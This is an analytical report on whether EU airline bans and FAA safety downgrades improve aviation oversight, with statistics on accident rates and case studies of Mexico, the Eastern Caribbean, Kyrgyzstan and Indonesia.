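Estimates of what Mexico's 2021 downgrade cost its airlines vary widely. Aviación al Día (2022) reported a loss of $460 million. In 2023 Diana Olivares, head of Mexico's air transport chamber, put it at more than $1 billion, according to Skift. Her estimate covers a longer period, but it also comes from an industry that wanted the government to act. The immediate effect was smaller than airlines had warned, according to Mexico Business News' *Air Safety Rating Downgrade Less Damaging Than Expected*. The reports of a small early effect and larger later losses could both be right, since a freeze on new flights costs little at first and more as the market grows.

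AirInsight reported that airlines may have lost up to 2.3 million passengers, some of them to American competitors. The pandemic makes it hard to say how much of this loss was due to the rating. American airlines carried 71.5 per cent of the traffic in 2022, more than before the pandemic but less than the 86.4 per cent they carried in 2021.

Mexico had lost Category 1 once before. The government resolved the FAA's findings in four months that time, but this did not prevent the second, much longer downgrade.

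### Why accident records rarely settle the question

Take a country with 100,000 flights a year and an accident rate of 7.86 per million, the African rate in 2025. Over five years it would expect 500,000 × 7.86 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3.93 accidents. If the risk stayed exactly the same after a ban, the Poisson distribution gives these chances for the next five years:

- no accidents: e^−3.93 = 2.0 per cent
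- one accident: 3.93 × e^−3.93 = 7.7 per cent
- none or one: 9.7 per cent

About one such country in ten would therefore seem to have become much safer even if the ban had no effect. Missing a real improvement is more likely. If the ban halved the risk, the country would still have two or more accidents 58 per cent of the time.

Researchers could combine data from several countries and compare the five years before each ban with the five years after. They would need about 12 countries of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of risk at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 55 to detect a fall of a quarter. The EU currently bans all airlines from only 16 countries, and many of these have far less traffic than the example. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 0.89 million flights in 2025, an average of fewer than 20,000 per country. A country with that many flights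 a year and the same accident rate has nearly an even chance of no accidents in five years.

Counting minor incidents would provide more data, but the number of reports depends on how willing people are to make them. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on combining accident databases, cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame as a reason for not reporting. It also cites American data in which accidents led to more voluntary reports. A regulator that wins pilots' trust may therefore record more incidents even as flying becomes safer.

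### Bans that follow a run of crashes

A country that has just had several crashes will probably have fewer in the next few years, even if nothing changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Imagine 50 countries with the same underlying risk, each expecting two accidents in five years. By chance, about seven will have four or more, and those seven will average about 4.5. If the EU then banned their airlines, their average over the next five years would be expected to fall to two, a drop of more than half, even if the ban had no effect.

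Regression to the mean could easily distort any study of the EU list. In 2005, just before the first list, airlines from Kyrgyzstan, Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea and Congo (Brazzaville) had accidents, and the Commission later took measures against all five countries. But its 2025 decisions on Suriname and Tanzania relied mainly on inspections of their regulators, so the problem should matter less in those cases.

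A simple comparison of accidents before and after a ban would overstate the ban's effect, because flying was becoming safer almost everywhere. The effects of individual measures are also hard to separate, because technical assistance often accompanies a ban and the EU and the FAA often act against the same countries.

A better study would compare banned countries with others that had equally bad records and similar fleets but were not banned. Comparing countries just above and just below the American pass mark could be even fairer, because their regulators should differ little. But the FAA does not publish its assessment reports, so outside researchers cannot tell which countries were close to the mark.

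### Who is protected

People who fly to, from or over the banning country are the most certain to benefit, but even their gain is probably too small to show up in accident statistics. Suppose a ban stopped 10,000 flights a year to Europe by airlines with the African accident rate, and airlines with the world average rate of 1.27 accidents per million flights replaced them. The ban would prevent 0.066 accidents a year, or about one every 15 years. The true figure could be lower, because local airports and weather also endanger the replacement airlines.

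An EU ban does not directly protect people in the banned airline's own country. The airline can still fly at home and to countries outside the EU, according to *EU-imposed operating bans in air transport*, guidance from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom. Residents often have no other airline to choose. They benefit only if the ban leads to better oversight, but they may then gain more than anyone in Europe because they take most of the airline's flights.

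Mozambique shows that a ban can affect international and domestic passengers differently. When the EU banned the country's airlines in 2011, the national carrier, LAM, could continue flying from Maputo to Lisbon by hiring a Boeing 767 and crew from a Portuguese company, according to Aviation Report's *African airlines say they are 'being progressively destroyed' by EU blacklist* (2011). Passengers to Lisbon therefore travelled under European supervision, while domestic passengers still depended on Mozambique's own regulator, which the EU distrusted.

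A ban could make local flying more dangerous if an airline moved its worst aircraft from European routes to domestic or regional ones. After a Yemenia airliner crashed in 2009, the EU's transport commissioner, Antonio Tajani, objected to airlines that "fly at different standards when they operate inside and outside Europe", according to a news report reposted in the online forum thread *EU ban ..lifted*. The European Commission also says that some airlines with poor standards have stayed away from Europe to avoid an investigation. Those airlines presumably still fly elsewhere.

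Such statements make displacement plausible but don't show its scale. Researchers could measure it by using flight-tracking data to follow individual aircraft before and after a ban, and comparing them with aircraft of the same type at airlines that were free to fly to Europe. An airline might also sell its aircraft or return them to a leasing company. Some countries outside Europe unofficially copy the EU list, which would leave a banned airline with fewer places to send its aircraft.

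### What passengers do with the information

Half of Europeans have heard of the Air Safety List, but only 12 per cent check it before flying, according to a 2026 Eurobarometer survey summarised by the European Commission's Representation in Luxembourg. Only 8 per cent say they would still book a flight with a listed airline. The Commission presents this as evidence that the list clearly affects behaviour.

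The survey answers are weak evidence of how travellers actually book. The booking question states that the airline is on the list, but most travellers would never check. Respondents also give up nothing by saying they would refuse to fly, whereas a tourist in Nepal who has already paid for a tour, or whose only alternative is a long journey by road, may decide differently. Some people may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Booking records from before and after an airline was added to the list would be much better evidence, particularly on routes where passengers had another choice.

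Companies may make more use of the EU's list of banned airlines than individual travellers do. When the EU banned Philippine airlines in 2010, none of them had flown to Europe since 1999. Philippine officials quoted by The Independent said European tour operators still cancelled packages because insurers had warned them about the flights between islands.

### Pressure or punishment?

African airlines have argued that bans ruin the companies that most need money for safety. A banned airline loses its European routes, pays more for insurance and finds it harder to borrow. Some people from affected countries told the Commission's evaluators that these losses could make safety improvements hard to finance and threaten an airline's survival. The objection is strongest when an airline meets international standards but its regulator does not, because the airline is punished for a failure it cannot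 correct.

It is less clear that a ban deprives the regulator itself of money. The government can still pay for inspectors, and a few dozen would cost a tiny fraction of the tourism losses estimated for the Philippines. But the losses fall on airlines and hotels, while ministers and parliaments control the laws and budgets, so the pressure works only if those businesses can get the government to act.

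The main argument for bans is that the alternatives are weak. ICAO cannot compel a government to act. It found in 2009 that Suriname's inspectors lacked certain legal powers, and they still lacked them in 2025. But the EU's 2010 ban on one Surinamese airline had achieved no more than ICAO's advice.

The threat of a ban is therefore probably most useful where airlines have valuable foreign routes to lose and the state can reform, as in Kazakhstan. It can work before anyone loses business, because the Commission often warns regulators privately and gives them time to fix problems. Where a country has few flights to Europe and little money for inspectors, a ban still protects European travellers, but it is much less likely to make flying within the country safer unless someone also helps build the regulator.

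## Can outside help build a working regulator?

Outside experts can draft rules for a weak regulator, train its inspectors and rehearse an assessment with it, but they cannot pass the country's laws or pay the regulator's staff year after year. Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines left the EU Air Safety List in June 2026, had both foreign help and a government willing to do its part. Other regulators have remained weak despite years of advice, and some have improved and then declined.

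### Why regulators stay weak

A regulator needs specialists in flight operations, maintenance and crew licensing even if it supervises only a few small airlines. If the smallest workable team costs $1 million a year, a country with a million flights a year could pay for it by charging $1 per flight. A country with 20,000 flights, slightly more than the average in sub-Saharan Africa, would have to charge $50.

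Specialists are also hard to keep. Someone who can judge a pilot-training programme or a major overhaul has often worked for an airline, and may go back to one if the government pays less. An authority can pay to train inspectors and then lose them to the companies they inspect. According to the European Commission, European experts found too few experienced staff in all three specialities in Tanzania. The regulator had also based its staffing plan on unrealistic estimates of how long inspectors need to prepare for a visit or follow up on its findings.

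Fees from airlines and passengers do not help fund a regulator if the treasury keeps them. The Commission gave two fundamental reasons for Suriname's poor oversight, a lack of structural funding and the regulator's failure to enforce its rules. But a regulator with its own funding can still perform poorly. Algeria's is financially autonomous, yet by May 2026 it had carried out few of its corrective plans.

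Political control is harder to document. A government may own the airline that its regulator ought to ground, and officials who could lose their jobs for grounding it have a reason not to. Frequent changes in leadership can also stop reforms halfway. When the European Commission removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from the list, it stressed that the regulator still needed stable leadership and government support.

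### Who helps, and who pays

ICAO's campaign to help states meet its standards is called No Country Left Behind. ICAO's regional offices do much of the practical work. For the Eastern Caribbean, ICAO runs technical missions, online seminars, and meetings meant to keep ministers committed. Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States support this work.

The European Union pays for projects that EASA runs. Some are small, such as a five-day visit to Poland by Ukrainian and Azerbaijani airport inspectors in April 2026, described in EASA's *Study visit of Ukrainian and Azerbaijani aerodrome inspectors to Poland* (2026). A larger project supports Africa's regional oversight bodies and tries to improve safety data collection there. The EU also asks its member states to help individual countries directly and to report that help through an ICAO database, so that donors can avoid duplicating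 one another's work.

The FAA gives advice to regulators it has downgraded. Its staff meet monthly with the Eastern Caribbean authority, for example, although a US government shutdown delayed some meetings, according to Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*. Governments can also hire consultants. Belize is using two firms, CAAi and ALG, to build an independent regulator and a new legal framework, according to Halldale's *Belize Begins Major Aviation Regulatory Overhaul* (2026).

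Help from the EU or the FAA has an advantage over general training because the adviser knows what the assessors will look for. But a regulator may be reluctant to reveal its worst problems to an adviser whose employer can also restrict the country's airlines.

### Sharing inspectors between countries

A regional safety oversight organization lets several states pool inspectors or tasks. The main argument for one is that small states can share specialists whom none could justify hiring alone. For example, if six states each have one day of work a week for a helicopter specialist, together they have enough for a full-time job.

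ICAO distinguishes three levels of power:

- **Level 1:** The body advises its members and coordinates their work, for example by drafting common rules.
- **Level 2:** It also carries out some oversight tasks for them, such as inspections, but each state still issues its own certificates.
- **Level 3:** It performs functions on the states' behalf, which can include issuing certificates.

The table compares five of these bodies. Budgets and average audit scores come from ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Similar Mechanisms*, which gives scores for December 2019. Members, powers and funding come mostly from ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025).

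| Body | Members | Powers | Main funding | Annual budget | Average audit score, 2019 | Members whose airlines the EU bans, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East African agency (CASSOA) | 8 | Level 1 | Members and donors | $4 million | 62.73% | DR Congo, Tanzania |
| West African body for mostly English-speaking states (BAGASOO) | 7 | Levels 1 and 2 | Members, fees and donors | $1.3 million | 53.41% | Liberia, Sierra Leone |
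| West African monetary union's unit (URSAC) | 8 | Level 1, with some higher functions | The union's commission | $1.9 million | 65.02% | None |
| Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) | 10 | Level 1, with some Level 2 functions | Members, fees, donors and a World Bank project | $1.2 million | 50.13% | None |
| Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) | 6 | Level 3 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | None |

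ICAO's tables have no separate entry for the Eastern Caribbean authority. Its level comes from slides by Radu (2017), which cite an ICAO evaluation.

Each regional body's score is the average of its members' own audit scores, so it does not measure what the body achieved. South America's body spent about $54,000 per member, compared with about $667,000 for East Africa's, but its members averaged 84.64 per cent, probably because they had stronger national regulators to begin with. A fair evaluation would compare the change in each state's score after it joined with the change over the same period in similar states that stayed out.

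Membership in a regional body is not enough on its own. Of the 16 countries under a country-wide EU ban in June 2026, ICAO's 2025 list shows 14 as members of at least one such body, all except Eritrea and São Tomé and Príncipe. This does not show that the bodies are useless, because countries with weak regulators have the most reason to join, and three of the 14 belong only to a Middle Eastern and North African organization that dates from 2024.

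Some regional bodies have the same money problems as their members. The West African monetary union planned to finance its agency partly through charges on aviation, including a passenger safety charge. ICAO listed this funding as not yet operational in both its earlier table and its August 2025 table.

At a 2023 forum in Nairobi, participants warned that funding problems and overlapping structures could hold back Africa's regional bodies. It took place during a meeting of the steering committee for ICAO's African safety plan (the AFI Plan). The EU then paid for a study of the problem, *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025). The study found that regional bodies duplicated their members' work and sometimes provided services nobody had requested, and that governments were already reluctant to approve contributions.

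Africa's regional bodies have overlapping memberships. All 17 members of one organization, AAMAC, also belong to another regional body. AAMAC has agreed to deal only with air navigation to avoid competing with two of the others. Tanzania belongs to both the East African and the southern African bodies, but its regulator still had too few qualified inspectors in 2024.

Konzali and colleagues advise against merging the organizations soon, because a merger would take years and the existing bodies need clearer legal powers first. They suggest funding them through a charge on flights or passengers, which IATA or ICAO would help collect. This could provide steady funding, but airlines would have to pay the charge, and governments would have to agree that the money would not pass through their treasuries.

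### The Eastern Caribbean's lost rating

The Eastern Caribbean authority has taken pooling further than the other four bodies. It supervises aviation for Saint Lucia, Grenada, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the FAA gives all six a single rating.

The Eastern Caribbean states first received Category 1 in 2006, after each had enacted matching aviation laws and their new joint authority had recertified the regional airline LIAT, according to Searchlight (2006). The FAA moved them to Category 2 on 8 May 2020. FAA (2020) explains the downgrade only by giving the standard definition of Category 2, which covers problems ranging from missing laws to untrained staff.

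According to the governments, the FAA made 14 recommendations after a review in 2019, and the authority had fully addressed 11 of them, Caribbean News Service reported. The other three required changes to legislation. The governments called these regulatory matters that cast no doubt on the safety of the region's airlines. That may understate the problem, since an inspector who lacks the necessary legal powers can be unable to act on a danger.

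A shared authority can hire one team of inspectors for six countries, but each country must still pass its own laws. In March 2025, regaining the Category One rating still depended on legislation in every member state, according to Antigua.news' *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (2025), so a delay in one parliament can hold up the rating for all six countries.

LIAT cannot start flights to American territories until the rating improves. Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, said in 2025 that the region had fixed the gaps and hoped to regain Category 1 by early 2026 (The Daily Herald, *LIAT eyes servicing US territories once FAA Cat. 1 status restored*, 2025). The authority's director-general later said it had completed the major regulatory reforms and was ready for an FAA visit (ABS TV Radio, *ECCAA Reports Progress in Efforts to Regain Category One Aviation Status*).

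The FAA's April 2025 list still had the authority in Category 2, and there is no sign of a change since. ICAO's web page on its help for the authority, which already links to a list of 2027 meetings, still gives regaining Category 1 as a goal.

### Kyrgyzstan's removal from the EU list

Kyrgyzstan's problem in 2006 was partly registration shopping. European experts visited that September and found that most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their principal place of business elsewhere, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). The regulator also lacked the capacity to enforce ICAO's standards. In October the European Commission banned all Kyrgyz-certified airlines from the EU.

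The ban did not bring effective reform for well over a decade. Kyrgyzstan tried and failed several times to meet European requirements, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026). The government says its successful effort began in 2022 with a reorganisation of aviation, backed by the president.

Kyrgyzstan and the Commission resumed contact in 2023, and the EU launched an assistance project that EASA carried out. By June 2025 the project had included one remote exercise and one visit, during which the experts ran a practice version of an official EU assessment. They found that the regulator's structure suited its size, but that the country had not fully adopted ICAO's standards on crew licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, dangerous goods and safety management. It also had not settled who should investigate serious incidents. The practice assessment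 gave Kyrgyzstan a list of faults to correct before a formal visit.

The government also announced in May 2025 that it had hired Catalin Radu, who had run neighbouring Kazakhstan's regulator. Kazakh officials credited him with helping to end the EU's enhanced monitoring of their airlines.

Changes then came quickly. By October 2025 Kyrgyzstan's parliament had adopted a new Air Code, and the regulator reported doubling its staff in flight operations, licensing and airworthiness. Its inspectors practised the new certification procedures on four airlines. The European Commission still refused to send an assessment team until the law was in force and the regulator had recertified all the airlines. It also wanted no more airlines than the inspectors could supervise.

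Between December 2025 and February 2026, the regulator reassessed every airline under the new rules, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to 8. If the staffing figures are right, it then had about five times as many inspectors per airline as before (2 × 21 ÷ 8 = 5.25). Closing weak or inactive companies raised that ratio more than recruitment did. ch-aviation (2026) reported seven active certificates in June. It is unclear how many of the airlines that lost their certificates had still been flying, or whether any will seek a certificate in another country.

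European experts visited Kyrgyzstan from 23 to 27 March 2026 and judged the new law an acceptable basis for oversight. They found two airlines, AeroStan and Avia Traffic, generally satisfactory, and made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. At a hearing on 20 May, the regulator said it had closed 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. The Commission removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from the list on 8 June.

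The Commission had refused Armenia's request six months earlier, but the experts had found more serious weaknesses there than in Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan also presented an analysis of the cause of each problem. Even so, the Commission accepted Kyrgyzstan's latest corrections without a second visit.

Several weaknesses remained:

- The regulator did not adequately supervise non-destructive testing, which maintenance companies use to find cracks and other hidden flaws without damaging the part.
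- Refresher training and document control needed further work.
- Inspectors needed more consistent checklists and a more consistent way of handling findings.
- The procedures for qualifying inspectors to check flights on different aircraft types needed improvement.

Kyrgyzstan must report before each meeting of the EU Air Safety Committee, and member states will prioritize ramp inspections of its airlines. The Commission can reimpose the ban if it finds an imminent risk.

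In March 2026 Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, asked executives from Airbus and the leasing company BBAM to help get the country off the EU blacklist, according to Interfax's *Kyrgyzstan expects to soon leave EU flight safety blacklist* (2026). That month the state airport company signed an agreement to buy two Airbus jets from BBAM, which it plans to use for flights to Germany. These commercial interests may explain why the government was willing to spend money on its regulator. They do not show that lobbying influenced the Commission's decision, for which it gave detailed technical reasons.

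The evidence of improvement concerns the regulator, not crashes. Kyrgyz officials counted 52,000 flights in 2025, according to Trend. Even if Kyrgyz airlines had flown all of them, the world average accident rate would mean only one accident in about 15 years. Accident statistics will therefore probably not show for many years whether the reforms worked.

### Has help worked without the threat of a ban?

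Regulators can improve when their countries are not under a ban. Nigeria's overall ICAO score rose by about 21 points between 2023 and 2026, to above 90 per cent, and Côte d'Ivoire's is also above 90 per cent. The EU had no country-wide ban on either. Both countries belong to regional oversight bodies, but it is unknown how much those bodies or other outsiders contributed. Both governments knew that a bad enough record could lead to a ban.

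In Suriname, audits and membership in a Caribbean oversight body achieved little without pressure, as failings that ICAO found in 2009 persisted into 2025. The regional body had a budget of $400,000 for all its members. The FAA wasn't applying pressure either, as its records still placed Suriname in Category 1 in April 2025. The regulator presented a broad reform plan only after the EU had visited and a hearing on a possible ban was approaching, while the government looked for more money to pay for it.

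Technical help combined with the threat of a ban can also fail. Tanzania's regulator received support promptly after the EU's visit in December 2024, but it could not train enough inspectors or fix its procedures before the Commission banned all the country's airlines six months later. New inspectors need time to qualify, so a short deadline encourages a regulator to claim fixes that exist only on paper.

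Angola shows how progress can stall once the pressure eases. The EU lifted its remaining restrictions on the national airline, TAAG, in 2019, and EASA gave the regulator a report with recommendations in December 2020. When the Commission asked about those recommendations in June 2025, the regulator sent a new master plan for reform instead of an answer. By then EASA had found serious faults at TAAG again. The regulator could show only partial progress when it met European officials in March 2026.

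The best-documented recoveries, in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan, took place under EU bans or restrictions, and Indonesia's reforms also followed a ban. Donors concentrate their help on countries in trouble, so few regulators have received substantial help without facing a penalty. Belize may become such a case, since it was not on the EU list in June 2026 and had no FAA rating in April 2025, but its consultants have only just begun work.

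## What happened in Indonesia after the bans?

Indonesia's aviation regulator was weak and its airlines had just had several fatal crashes when the United States downgraded the regulator in April 2007 and the European Union banned all the country's airlines in July. By June 2018, Indonesia scored above the world average in ICAO's audits, and both restrictions had ended. Two crashes then killed 251 people in less than three years.

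### Growth and the crashes of 2007

Indonesia deregulated its airlines in 2001, and dozens of new ones appeared, according to AviationPros' *Indonesia's Aviation Safety 'Very Low'* (2007). A new airline needed only two aircraft and the crews to fly them, according to Oxford Business Group's *Aviation worries*. The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had to supervise all the airlines. Indonesia had more than 300 aircraft accidents between 1998 and 2007, according to *Summary of the Terminal Evaluation Results*, a review by the Japanese aid agency JICA of its work in Indonesia.

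On 1 January 2007, an Adam Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea off Sulawesi, killing all 102 people on board. The pilots had been trying to fix a faulty navigation system and did not stop the aircraft from rolling over. Indonesia's accident investigators found 154 recorded defects related to that system in the last three months of 2006. They found no evidence that the airline had trained the pilots to recover from an unusual attitude.

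On 7 March a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 landed much too fast at Yogyakarta, ran off the runway and burned. The crash killed 21 people, according to the Jakarta Post (2008). The captain had continued the approach despite repeated automatic warnings and the co-pilot's call to abandon the landing.

Both crews made serious mistakes, but Indonesian experts also blamed the country's aviation system. Days after the Garuda crash, a government fact-finding team reported weak regulation, too few qualified staff and outdated technology. Later that month, the DGCA assessed 21 airlines and found that none fully met its safety rules, according to AviationPros' *Indonesia's Airlines Fail Safety Test* (2007).

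ICAO had audited Indonesia in February, between the two crashes. It found that the country lacked 45.05 per cent of what effective oversight required, compared with an average of 40.31 per cent for the 66 states audited by then, according to AeroSafety World (2008). That gap of about five points would not have been enough on its own to single Indonesia out.

### Two foreign decisions

The FAA moved Indonesia to Category 2 on 16 April 2007, citing serious concerns about the DGCA's oversight, according to the U.S. Embassy Jakarta. Indonesia had held Category 1 since 1997 (Van Wagenen, 2016, *Indonesia Awarded Category 1 Safety Rating by the FAA*), including during the years of rapid growth. Indonesian officials offered more documents and complained that the FAA had skipped its usual assessment. American officials told them the decision was final, according to a diplomatic cable published as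 Scoop's *Cablegate*.

In July the EU banned every Indonesian airline. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 787/2007* (2007) justifies the ban by citing the DGCA's own assessment of the airlines, poor ICAO audit results, inadequate replies to the Commission's questions and the American downgrade, which the FAA had made without its usual assessment.

The EU ban stopped no Garuda flights because the airline had already cancelled its services to Rome and Amsterdam, according to VOA News. A consultant interviewed by VOA did not expect other Asian governments to follow the EU, partly because China and Japan had large investments in Indonesia.

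| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2007 | The FAA lowers Indonesia to Category 2. |
| 4 July 2007 | The EU bans all Indonesian airlines. |
| 2009 | Indonesia adopts a new aviation law. |
| 13 July 2009 | The EU removes Garuda and three other airlines from its list. |
| May 2014 | ICAO audits Indonesia again. |
| 28 December 2014 | An Indonesia AirAsia jet crashes, killing 162 people. |
| August 2016 | The FAA restores Category 1. |
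| October 2017 | ICAO checks Indonesia's corrections. |
| 14 June 2018 | The EU lifts the rest of its ban. |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people. |
| 9 January 2021 | Sriwijaya Air flight 182 crashes, killing 62 people. |

### What changed in the law and the regulator

The 2009 Aviation Act replaced a 1992 law. It introduced safety management systems, which airlines use to find and correct hazards before they cause accidents, according to *Indonesia Progress of Implementing the State Safety Programme (SSP)* (2018), a paper Indonesia submitted to ICAO. The act also required scheduled airlines to have at least ten aircraft and to own five of them.

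The DGCA then began recertifying airlines under new safety regulations. Garuda and the charter company Airfast went through a complete audit, while Mandala Airlines and Premiair had one that covered only the new requirements. European experts who visited in June 2009 found that the DGCA now tracked each fault from discovery to correction. The following month, the European Commission removed these four airlines from its list through *Commission Regulation (EC) No 619/2009* (2009).

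Few airlines closed in this early stage, unlike in Kyrgyzstan. The original ban covered 51 airlines, according to AIN (2018). The 2009 regulation lists 47 as still banned, which together with the four released also makes 51. Adam Air did lose its operating certificate in 2008, however, and Mandala closed in 2014. The DGCA revoked four certificates and suspended 11 between 2017 and the EU's visit in March 2018.

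Staffing took longer to improve. In August 2015, International Business Times reported that the regulator was still short of staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/871* (2018) reported that by March 2018 the number of inspectors had "increased significantly" since 2016 and the budget for oversight and inspector training was growing. It gives neither the number of inspectors nor their pay, so it is unclear whether the regulator could compete with airlines for experienced people.

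The European team also found that the DGCA carried out most of its planned inspections and had stopped switching between foreign models for its regulations. But its inspectors still needed training in how deeply to examine an airline, how to find the cause of a fault and when to consider it corrected.

### Help from Australia and Japan

Australia began a transport safety programme in Indonesia after the Garuda crash and committed about A$43 million to it between 2007 and 2015. The programme approved 97 projects in air, sea and land transport and trained more than 10,000 officials, according to DFAT's *Review of the Indonesia Transport Safety Assistance Package (ITSAP) 2014/15* (2015), a review for the Australian government. The results lasted better in agencies that run services, such as search and rescue, than in regulators. The programme monitored its spending and activities more closely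 than its effects.

Japan's project ran from 2010 to 2015 and provided the equivalent of about 15 years of one expert's work. The Japanese experts helped design satellite-based flight procedures, which reduce the need for ground equipment that is hard to install across thousands of islands. They also helped the DGCA collect and analyse safety reports from airlines.

JICA rated this project's effectiveness "very high" in early 2015, less than a year after an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses. Both judgements can be right, because the Japanese evaluators mostly counted products such as published flight procedures, certified staff and finished manuals, while ICAO judged the whole oversight system.

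Indonesia now advises neighbouring Timor-Leste on certifying aircraft and airlines, according to a presentation by Indonesia's Directorate General of Civil Aviation (2026). The directorate also reports that 24 of its inspectors have an ICAO inspector qualification.

### Ten years of audit scores

| Date | Indonesia | World average |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | 54.95% | 59.69% |
| May 2014 | Below average in all eight areas | |
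| October 2017 | 80.34% | |
| September 2026, latest reported | 78.85% | 70.6% |

The 2007 figures are 100 minus the shortfalls ICAO published. The latest figures come from RRI's *Ministry Announces Indonesia's Bid for ICAO Council Seat* (2026).

In the 2014 audit, Indonesia did best in airworthiness, scoring 61 per cent against a world average of 74, AviTrader reported. It scored 31 per cent in accident investigation. For "organization", which covers the regulator's structure and staffing, agency reports gave a score of 20 per cent, but *Local airlines struggling to meet safety standards* (Widhiarto, 2015) gave 17.6 per cent.

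No area scored above 61 per cent, so the overall score cannot have been higher than that. It was therefore at most about six points above its 2007 level, and may have been below it, after seven years of foreign restrictions, a new law and two aid programmes. ICAO had changed its questions between the two audits, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but there was clearly no dramatic recovery.

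Most of the measured improvement came in the next three and a half years. In November 2015 the transport ministry said it had completed 96.2 per cent of the corrective actions, according to The Nation's *Indonesia to boost aviation standards* (2015). ICAO confirmed the higher score only when it visited in October 2017. Indonesia later told ICAO that all eight critical elements of oversight had improved.

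The small decline since then may reflect a change in the audit rather than worse oversight. ICAO adopted new audit questions in January 2022, which changed every country's score. Thailand's fell from 66.08 to 61.60 per cent, according to Nusaterkini. Antara News reported in 2025 that Indonesia was preparing, with French help, for an audit under the newer 2024 questions.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, four and a half months after the EU lifted its ban. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that had been in service for about two months. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual. On flight 610 the sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots lost control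 while trying to counteract MCAS.

Boeing and the FAA, which had certified that design, were responsible for it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false sensor reading activated MCAS. The two flights had different airlines, crews and national regulators, so poor Indonesian oversight is very unlikely to have been the main cause.

But there were also maintenance failures. Lion Air's mechanics had installed the faulty sensor the day before the crash. A repair company in the United States had calibrated it wrongly, and Indonesia's investigators could not establish that the mechanics had tested it properly after installation. The crew of the next flight had the same trouble with MCAS that the crew of flight 610 would later have. They landed safely in Jakarta but left important details out of their report, and mechanics then released the aircraft to fly again.

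Better maintenance or reporting could therefore have prevented this crash, but hundreds of other aircraft would still have had the flawed design. Indonesia's regulator was responsible for supervising Lion Air's maintenance, though it could hardly have been expected to find a flaw that the FAA had missed.

### Sriwijaya Air 182

The Sriwijaya crash involved a 26-year-old Boeing 737-500, a model without MCAS. After take-off from Jakarta on 9 January 2021, the autothrottle reduced power on the left engine while the right engine's lever stayed where it was. A monitor that should have switched off the autothrottle reacted late, and the pilots did not notice the growing difference in power soon enough. The aircraft rolled left and dived into the sea.

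Maintenance and training mattered more in this crash than the aircraft's design. Pilots had repeatedly reported autothrottle problems. Mechanics considered them solved when the system passed its self-test, so the underlying fault remained. Investigators also found that Indonesia had no national guidance on training pilots to prevent and recover from unusual attitudes, which may have contributed to the airline's inadequate training. Investigators of the Adam Air crash had found the same gap 13 years earlier.

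The European team had visited Sriwijaya in March 2018. It praised the airline's safety management but recommended a better way of checking whether each aircraft's maintenance was up to date. The team had also noticed that the DGCA's inspectors were weak at finding the causes of faults, a problem that resembles the failure to repair this autothrottle. The resemblance shows that meeting the EU's standard left important problems unsolved, though it does not prove that a stricter inspector would have found the fault.

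### The accident record

Reliable yearly accident rates would be the best way to judge Indonesia's reforms, but the available counts don't form a consistent series. Australia's DFAT reports seven serious accidents in 2011, three in 2012, seven in 2013 and five in 2014. JICA's figure of more than 300 in 1998–2007 averages over 30 a year, so it must include many minor events. DFAT's figures also include flights unrelated to Indonesian airlines. Of the 56 deaths it reports for 2012, 45 were on a Russian manufacturer's demonstration flight.

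The largest crashes are easier to count consistently. The table includes Indonesian airliners in crashes that killed more than 50 people.

| Period | Crashes | State of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | Mandala 091 (2005), Adam Air 574 (2007) | Rapid growth, then both foreign restrictions |
| 2008–2017 | Indonesia AirAsia 8501 (2014), Trigana 267 (2015) | New law, foreign aid, and most of the rise in audit scores |
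| 2018–2025 | Lion Air 610 (2018), Sriwijaya 182 (2021) | No US or EU restrictions after June 2018 |

There were two such crashes in each period. Indonesian airlines carried several times as many passengers in the last period as in the first, so the risk to each passenger probably fell. But a count of two is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2, so these counts are too small to show how much the risk fell or when.

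Three of the four crashes since 2008 involved airlines that the EU had already cleared: Indonesia AirAsia (cleared in 2010), Lion Air (2016) and Sriwijaya (2018). The fourth involved Trigana, which was still banned. The cleared airlines included the country's largest and made many more flights than Trigana, so the crashes do not show that the EU cleared the wrong airlines.

### Did the bans cause the recovery?

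The EU's ban clearly influenced particular reforms. In April 2008 the Commission refused to remove any Indonesian airline from its list of banned airlines because neither the regulator nor Garuda had finished correcting its problems. Garuda was then recertified, and the Commission cited the recertification when it let the airline back in. In February 2009 Indonesia also notified ICAO of departures from ICAO's operating standards that could have affected safety. It withdrew them in March, while seeking removal from the list.

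However, domestic pressure began before either foreign decision. The government's fact-finding team and the DGCA's critical assessment of the airlines both came in March 2007, in response to the crashes. Australia's aid also followed the Garuda crash. Indonesia might therefore have begun reforming without a ban, though perhaps less thoroughly.

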